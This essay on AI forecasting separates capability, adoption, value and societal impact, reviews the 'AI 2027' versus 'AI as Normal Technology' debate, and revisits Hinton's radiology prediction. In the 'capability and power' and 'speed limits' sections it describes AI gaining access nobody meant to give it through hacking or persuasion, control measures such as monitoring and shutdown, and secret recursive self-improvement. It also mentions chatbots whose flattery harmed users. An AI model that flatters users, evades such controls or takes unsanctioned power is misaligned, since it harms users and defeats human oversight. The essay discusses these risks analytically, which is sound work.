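# Capability, adoption, value and societal impact as separate questions in AI forecasting

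## Four questions: what AI can do, who uses it, what it is worth and what it changes

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take forms such as "AI will do most office work by 2030", which can mean four different things. It may mean that by 2030 an AI system could complete most office tasks to an acceptable standard. A good test would settle this even if no office had bought the system. It may mean that offices will give most of those tasks to AI, which can be settled only by counting the tasks they give it. It may mean that AI will produce most of the value of office work, which is different from doing most of the tasks, since a law firm could give AI nine-tenths of its documents and still earn most of its fees from the judgement of a few partners. Or it may mean that most people who now work in offices will have lost their jobs or moved to different ones.

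Capability, adoption, value and societal impact are separate questions, and a person can accept a claim about one and reject claims about the others without contradiction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be correct, because they are predicting different events. The study distinguishes three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change measurably. Value is a further question, because a tool can be worth a great deal to its users without changing employment.

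### Capability

Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. AI developers, universities and independent evaluators measure it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score of 80% is hard to interpret outside the benchmark, so the evaluation group METR instead estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures task length by paying skilled professionals to do the same tasks and timing them. The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

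An AI with a 27-hour time horizon may still be unable to take over a job made up of shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks it measures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A "two-hour task" is one that a newly hired worker could finish in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less time. Results in one field also transfer poorly to others. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer.

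Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is capable of. Success half the time is of little use where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, and METR estimates that some tasks of this kind are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the gap between performance on tests and in workplaces. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. The multiples are rough because Naam converted scores from another index to get the benchmark horizons, but their direction fits METR's own warnings.

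Capability also lacks a natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, and that no measure of AI has this property. The time horizon certainly lacks it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rate of improvement seems better established than the level. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic timing error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

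### Adoption and intensity of use

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity of use is how much of their work or time they give to it. News reports usually quote adoption, which is the larger number. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) for work in the previous week. In the same survey, 6.3% of work hours involved AI.

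Adoption figures depend on what counts as use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday. A forecast that "a quarter of workers will use AI" would have been about right for weekly use but far too high for daily use.

Surveys rely on workers' memory and honesty, and some workers hide their AI use. The alternative is to study logs of chatbot conversations, as AI companies do with their own data. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) matched a public collection of chats to a US government list of occupational tasks. Logs show what people ask for but not whether the answers were any good. Somerstep and colleagues also warn that a task can appear in the logs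 because someone was experimenting or supervising the AI at every step.

### Value

Value is what the results of using AI are worth to users, buyers or society. Researchers estimate it in several ways, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Time saved is the simplest measure of what AI is worth. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask workers who used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical week, and they leave out whether the faster work was also more valuable, which matters a great deal for coding tools.

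Revenue is what buyers pay the companies that sell AI. The figures come from company accounts and are fairly precise, but they measure the benefit to users only indirectly. Someone who uses a free chatbot every day adds nothing to subscription revenue, while a firm that buys a thousand licences adds a lot even if its staff rarely log in.

National statistical offices calculate productivity as output per hour worked or, more broadly, as output per unit of all inputs combined (total factor productivity). It comes closest to what people mean by economic progress, but many things besides AI affect it, and it largely misses free services.

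Economists measure that missing part as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and the price they do pay. For example, a reader who would have paid $30 for a book that cost $20 has a surplus of $10. Free services have no price to observe, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered people randomly chosen sums, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. They used the share who accepted at each sum to estimate an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026. That comes to $172 billion a year across about 115 million US users. Worldwide consumer revenue for the main sellers was about $14.2 billion in 2025, according to a forecast they cite.

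The size of that gap is uncertain. The offers were hypothetical, and the median value was only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts account for most of the total. The calculation also understates some values, because it counts nothing above $500 and 12% of respondents refused even that. Consumer surplus also leaves out sellers' profits and any harm or benefit to third parties. Still, a tenfold difference between users' benefit and sellers' consumer revenue is large enough that a forecast of one is a poor forecast of the other.

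### Societal impact

Societal impact covers the changes in jobs, learning, politics, safety or wellbeing that AI causes, directly or through expectations about it. Statistical offices record jobs and wages, education researchers compare test results, and political scientists and pollsters track opinion. These measures are often older and better than any measure of capability, but it is hard to tell whether AI caused the changes they record. Hiring of junior programmers can fall because of AI, because interest rates rose, or because firms hired too many a few years earlier, and the employment figures look the same in each case.

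Researchers also tend to measure the effects that somebody predicted. No existing statistic was tracking the spread of AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that both took most observers by surprise.

### Grounds for forecasting them separately

| Quantity | Usual measures | Who measures | Who sets the pace |
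|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores, time horizons | Developers, evaluators, universities | AI researchers and their investors |
| Adoption and intensity | Share of users, share of hours | Survey researchers, AI companies | Managers, workers, regulators |
| Value | Time saved, revenue, productivity, consumer surplus | Economists, accountants, statistical offices | Users, customers, competing firms |
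| Societal impact | Employment, learning, opinion | Statistical offices, social scientists | Employers, schools, voters, legislators |

The units in the table cannot be converted into one another. METR notes that doubling the time horizon, its own measure, does not double the amount of work that AI automates. A better model may need human help half as often, but the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, and each takes a person longer to sort out.

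Capability, adoption, value and societal impact also change at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues recount that when American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that AI need not repeat this delay, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor place the slow part later, in changes to organisations and laws. Individual users learn at a fairly predictable rate, but these changes need many people to act together, and nobody can say with much confidence when they will.

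Most importantly, the answer to one question does not determine the answer to the next. Economists' "exposure" scores rate how far AI could affect each occupation's tasks, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that these scores explain only about half of the variation in use between workers. People who do similar work differ widely in how many tasks they give to AI. Using AI may produce no value if checking its output takes as long as doing the work. AI can be valuable to a firm without changing employment if the firm takes on more projects with the same staff. Employment can also change first, as when managers stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later.

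A reasonable objection to separating the four questions is that their answers influence each other, which someone who forecasts each in isolation will miss. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems will speed up their own deployment, which would shrink the gaps seen with earlier technologies. They also observe that a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it. Both points are reasons to forecast the links explicitly, but they don't make a benchmark score a substitute for an employment forecast.

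### A worked example: working time saved

Suppose that 50% of workers use AI, that they use it for 5% of their hours, and that it saves 20% of the time in those hours. The share of all working time saved is

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

In a 40-hour week, that is 12 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users. Doubling any one factor doubles the saving, but some factors have more room to grow than others. If every worker adopted AI and nothing else changed, the saving would reach 1%. If adopters instead used it for half of their hours rather than a twentieth, the saving would be 5%. If AI instead cut the time for assisted work to zero, the saving would be 2.5%, and only wider or heavier use could raise it further.

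People may well use AI more when models improve, but they may not if their employer forbids it, if they have not found out what the models can do, or if they spend most of their day in meetings.

The same calculation works with the American survey figures if users and non-users work similar hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used AI, for about 16% of their work time. They saved about 21 minutes per assisted hour, which came to 2.2% of all work hours. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of workers used AI, for about 15% of their work time, and saved about 23 minutes per assisted hour. Nearly all of the growth in time saved therefore came from new users. The saving per assisted hour did not rise, although METR's time horizon went from under an hour to nearly five hours by the end of 2025.

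That comparison is suggestive at best. People who adopted later may have had less to gain than the enthusiasts who adopted first. The survey's highest answer option is "more than 4 additional hours", so it cannot distinguish a worker who saved five hours from one who saved twenty. Whether the hours saved increase output and show up in national productivity data also depends on what people do with them.

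### Trials, standard deviations and conditional forecasts

Comparing people who use AI with people who do not is a poor way to measure AI's effects, because the two groups already differ. Users may be younger, more skilled or more ambitious. In a randomized trial, researchers decide by lottery who is offered the tool, so with enough participants the groups are alike on average in everything else. A difference in results that is too large for chance is then an effect of the offer. If half of the students offered an AI tutor never open it, the effect on those who used it may be larger than the difference between the full groups. A trial also provides little evidence about what happens when everyone has the tool, because an AI-written cover letter that stands out today will not stand out once all applicants have one.

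Trials often report effects in standard deviations, which makes results from tests with different scales comparable. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. On a test with an average of 500 points and a standard deviation of 100, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 20 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it. One weakness of this unit is that the same 20 points look like a bigger effect in a group whose scores lie close together.

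A conditional forecast estimates one quantity on the assumption that another takes a stated value, such as economic growth given rapid AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of very high growth if AI progress is rapid and 5% if it is not, and thinks rapid progress is 40% likely. The overall chance of very high growth is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but thinks rapid progress is only 10% likely arrives at 7.5%. The second forecast is half the first only because the two forecasters disagree about how likely rapid progress is, not about how it would affect the economy.

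## The dispute between "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two groups of researchers published sharply different accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and soon outperform people at almost everything. Two weeks later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

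Much of the dispute is about how fast society would change if AI capabilities rose very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising. They have told readers not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it, because they expect gradual effects in either case. *AI 2027* argues that sufficiently capable AI would overcome the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies.

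### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI comes to affect society into four stages. First, researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Companies then build products with them. Next, people and firms start using the products. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms adapt. Different factors limit the pace of each stage.

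AI methods depend on ideas, computing power and money. Researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit. They think benefits and risks come from using AI, so they expect their conclusion to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Developers often find out whether a product works outside the laboratory only by trying it there. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within a few hours it played better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of the information a product would need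 about a firm is unwritten and differs from one firm to the next, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each.

Tests can mislead about how well an AI system will work in practice. Epic, a medical software company, built a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the system was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

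Early adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for and change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also give little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because that is too short a time for people to reorganise their work. ChatGPT apparently needed about another year to reach 200 million.

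Institutions adapt last and least predictably. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their whole factories around it.

The stages also feed back into one another, since early users reveal what is wrong with a product and developers then improve it, and each round takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor add an economic reason to expect gradual change. Once AI automates a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that AI does not yet do. Because the set of valuable tasks shifts while AI is learning to do them, AI is unlikely to automate most of the economy all at once.

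### AGI as a milestone

If effects arrive this way, no single level of capability should matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor defend that conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. They contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which was an undeniable success and had immediate effects. They argue that AGI would be hard to recognise and would change little on the day it arrived.

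Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three types. One type, impact-based definitions, refers to what AI does in the world. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which required systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is an example. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this definition potentially very useful, but they point out that it describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. Whether AI can do the job of a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, which can't be tested in a laboratory. Nobody could confirm that AI met the definition until it had spread through the economy.

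Behaviour-based definitions use test scores, which researchers can measure in advance but which are a poor guide to how well an AI would do a job. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but an AI could pass those exams and still be unable to replace a working physicist.

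The remaining type of definition concerns a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers cannot reliably observe this. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because AI could transform the economy long before it resembled a human mind in every respect.

This is a good argument against planning around a company's announcement that it has built AGI, but it does not rule out important thresholds. AI systems might become able to do AI research without human help, whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of this, and they accept that it could have some sudden effects even if wide adoption stayed slow.

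### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accuse Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI". The definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, along with ordering materials and directing experiments, which are powers an AI has only if people set it up to have them.

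The distinction between capability and power matters most for safety. People who fear a loss of control usually expect very capable systems to become powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. They list familiar engineering methods: restricting a system's access to what its task requires, monitoring it, and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a limit. They expect companies to do much of this unprompted, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors.

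Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, set out the AI Futures Project's objections in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepts these methods for early systems of roughly human ability. He thinks using them against much more capable systems would be like relying on ordinary password advice to keep out a national intelligence agency.

Capability and power are different, but some capabilities can be used to gain power. A system that is very good at breaking into computers or persuading people could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on the claim that AI will not be much better than well-equipped humans at tasks such as persuasion.

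### How AI might escape the speed limits

In *AI 2027*, AI first transforms the companies that build it. AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which do research faster still. In 2025 the authors expected this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, to begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and want to use the latest ones, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to them. Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress would be continuous, but points out that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

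Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. One such limit is the need for real-world data. Alexander answers that teenagers learn to drive within months, which suggests that self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more data than people do. If future systems learned as efficiently as teenagers, the product stage could be much shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one breakthrough would bring efficient learning in every field, since language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples but not others. Even with efficient learning, a car company would still have to prove to regulators that its cars were safe.

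AI might also make its own adoption easier. Factories had to be rebuilt to use electricity, but a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as she would consult a paralegal. Alexander argues that this is why people have adopted AI without waiting for institutions to approve it. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor drew the wrong lesson from a review of about 50 uses of prediction software, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most organisations still rely on decades-old statistical methods for these tasks, but he thinks language models spread through other uses instead. More capable systems might make adoption easier still, by working as "drop-in" replacements for employees or by helping companies to get rules changed.

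Both sides cite surveys of doctors. Alexander mentions a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two results are too far apart to describe the same behaviour, and the surveys probably differed in whom they asked and what they counted. Both predate the current models. Still, the first supports the narrower claim that professionals will use AI without waiting for their institutions, and the second supports the claim that a high rate of use can consist mostly of routine tasks.

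Competition could also speed up adoption. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly AI matters, however long others hold out. In *AI 2027*, the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

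Narayanan and Kapoor answer that haste often fails commercially. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media companies faced no such penalties, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their answer does not cover the military, one of the three adopters in *AI 2027*.

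Finally, some harms require hardly any adoption. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology thesis about slow effects on jobs but not about the dangers, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) likewise describes biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Security teams can use it to find and fix weaknesses first, and governments can pay for better defences throughout society.

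Slow diffusion may make this problem worse. A hospital that takes five years to adopt AI defences may face criminals who adopted AI attacks in a week. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in such defences, so their optimism here depends on institutions moving faster than their economic argument implies.

### What both sides accept

In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. The most important of its eleven points of agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, while doing virtually everything faster and cheaper. They agree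 that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that if companies develop and deploy them within a decade, events will not be normal at all.

That agreement is partly a matter of definition, because a system that adapts to new situations as well as the best people would cope with many of the obstacles that slow today's products. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build such a system soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than in April. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

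Both groups think it possible that AI will surpass human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still make occasional mistakes that no travel agent would make. On policy, they agree that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should disclose their safety measures, and that governments should watch for AI rapidly improving itself in secret.

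They promised further work on measurements that could distinguish between their two futures, but the statement contains no agreed list. The clearest shared indicator is strong AGI. If it were deployed within the decade, that would count as a failure of the normal-technology view. Another indicator is whether AI research becomes automated. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

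The two sides agree less about how to read earlier signs. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks of software and research tasks as important evidence that automated AI research is near. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests measure real work. They plan to turn their project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system for capabilities that are necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for large effects. They also want to track how quickly people adopt AI for high-stakes tasks. A sudden rise in that adoption would weaken their case.

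### Where the comparison with electricity holds

The history of electricity strongly supports one part of the normal-technology argument, that a business can own a useful technology without being organised to benefit from it. An insurance company that buys an excellent AI system still has to decide who checks its work, who answers for its errors and what the existing staff will do.

The comparison with electricity is weaker where AI could do things that electricity could not, such as designing a better version of itself or working out how to rearrange a factory. *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (Prospect, 2025) adds the objection that AI is far more unknowable than earlier technologies. This objection is less damaging, because Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that the social effects of a normal technology were predictable.

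The last stage, institutional change, can limit how much AI shortens the whole process, as an invented example shows. Suppose a technology needs 2 years of research, 3 years of product development, 5 years of early adoption and 15 years of institutional change, or 25 years in all. If AI made the research instantaneous, 23 years would remain. If it also made product development and early adoption ten times faster, those 8 years would shrink to 0.8 and the total would be 15.8. Real stages overlap, but the wait would still fall to a few years only if institutional change sped up too.

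"AI as Normal Technology" depends on the premise that better AI cannot do much to speed up the adaptation of organisations and laws. A system that learned a firm's unwritten knowledge on the job, as a new employee does, would put that premise in doubt, because the firm could fit the AI into its existing structure. Licensing and liability rules would still slow adoption.

The argument could also fail even if wide adoption remains slow, because a few AI companies, armies or criminals might be able to change the world on their own. How quickly insurance companies reorganise would then matter little. The history of electricity is little help here, because no one who had electricity early gained that kind of advantage from it.

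Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities and no end date for the period they describe. Alexander complains that he could not get them to commit to a timeline. They reply that year-by-year scenarios make sense only within the *AI 2027* worldview, and that human choices could still lead to very different futures. The reply describes their position fairly, but without dates or probabilities, that position is harder to check over time than a dated scenario such as *AI 2027*.

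### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made one specific prediction about capability in 2025, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think forecasting, unlike chess, mostly does not reward enormous amounts of calculation. Chance limits anyone's accuracy, and they believe good human teams are already close to that limit.

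Alexander sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. The best forecasters of 1980 were professional pundits. Researchers later found individuals who beat the pundits, and then teams that beat those individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this fits their view, because they count better tools and training, including AI, as part of human ability.

Metaculus has run the most direct comparison, giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

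| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The human lead almost disappeared within about a year. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would usually differ by at least that much through luck. However, the test could miss a moderate lead for either side, since even a gap of 8.9 points was not significant in late 2024. The best individual humans also remained ahead, with professionals taking the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

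Other contests suggest that people and bots forecast about equally well. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. The forecaster Robert de Neufville noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a separate benchmark that compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

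Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that result. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that AI forecasts tied to market prices follow those prices even when the market overreacts to news. In its client work, it has not found AI to be as good as its superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly surpass human teams at forecasting, and so far it has not. Their prediction leaves room for AI to catch up. For this reason, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A natural limit becomes more plausible if AI levels off near the best humans, but if AI keeps improving at the recent rate, it should be well ahead of them by mid-2027. The comparison may be harder by then, because top human forecasters already use AI in their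 research.

The persuasion prediction is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers tend to ask people to change an opinion or make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, and neither comes close to acting against one's own interests.

If AI clearly outperformed people at forecasting, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety more than their case on the economy. They say the two cases are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without the other. They are confident in human control partly because they believe AI will not greatly outperform people with good tools. If that belief proved wrong for forecasting, it would be harder to trust for persuasion. Their economic case depends on slow learning and slow institutions, which a better forecasting program would not remove.

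Early experience with AI forecasters supports both sides. One company founder told Alexander that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A single adopter made this gain without any institutional change. But the founder did not expect to repeat it, because his bot had already taken most of the easy money and competitors had arrived with similar systems.

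For most organisations, an accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, thinks bots are now close to the best humans at forecasting. He suspects that using their forecasts will be harder than producing them, because a decision-maker cannot learn from a bare probability why something is likely or what would change it. Users may also distrust a forecast. Alexander asked two forecasting bots about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which his own movement has invested heavily, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside what they were good at, and he kept hoping for a treaty.

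## Radiology: a forecast of replacement and what followed

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Quartz quotes him as adding that it might take ten, a qualification that many retellings omit. The ten years ended in November 2026.

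The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images and his prescription to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise. The prescription also assumed that reading images was most of a radiologist's job, that hospitals could hand it over to AI legally and without losing money, and that the number of scans would not grow too much.

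Hinton has since given up most of those assumptions. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he added that cheaper reading leads to more scans. He also said he had misunderstood the job, having based his idea of it on a former student who did not much like people and spent his career interpreting scans alone. Hinton now calls himself "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

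### Reading scans in tests and in hospitals

The prediction about image reading came true almost at once on some tests. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In breast imaging, *ESR Essentials*, a set of European practice recommendations, cites a system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test images. It also cites a review in which AI beat radiologists at reading images collected for a study, but was only about as good as radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening patients.

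Part of the explanation may be that doctors read scans differently in a study. Mousa describes an experiment with 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on test images was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy on real patients. If scores on a test don't show which doctors read better in practice, an AI system beating doctors on that test is weak evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

AI systems also lose accuracy at hospitals outside their training data, by as much as 20 percentage points. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and a model can learn features specific to the place its training data came from. Developers also tend to train on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Among 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38%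 had been tested at only one hospital, so a careful buyer has to retest a product on its own patients.

An older technology shows that even wide adoption may produce little value. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, later paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using it. By 2010, they used it on about 74% of US mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Doctors may have relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who viewed the same images without prompts found 68%. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

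### Clearances, use and employment

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The number of entries is a poor measure of medical benefit. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices listed by the end of 2025 went through a streamlined process. That process requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a review of 1,357 devices, of which researchers had tested only three for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

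About half of US radiologists use AI in some way. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate of 48%, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a 2026 opinion article, still gives roughly half. According to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026), they use it to flag possible abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per kidney image. But intensity of use seems much lower than the adoption rate, since Mousa finds that a typical practice uses AI on a small subset of its scans. In a 2025 survey of organisations that were testing or using AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success.

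Meanwhile, the number of active US radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, although US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

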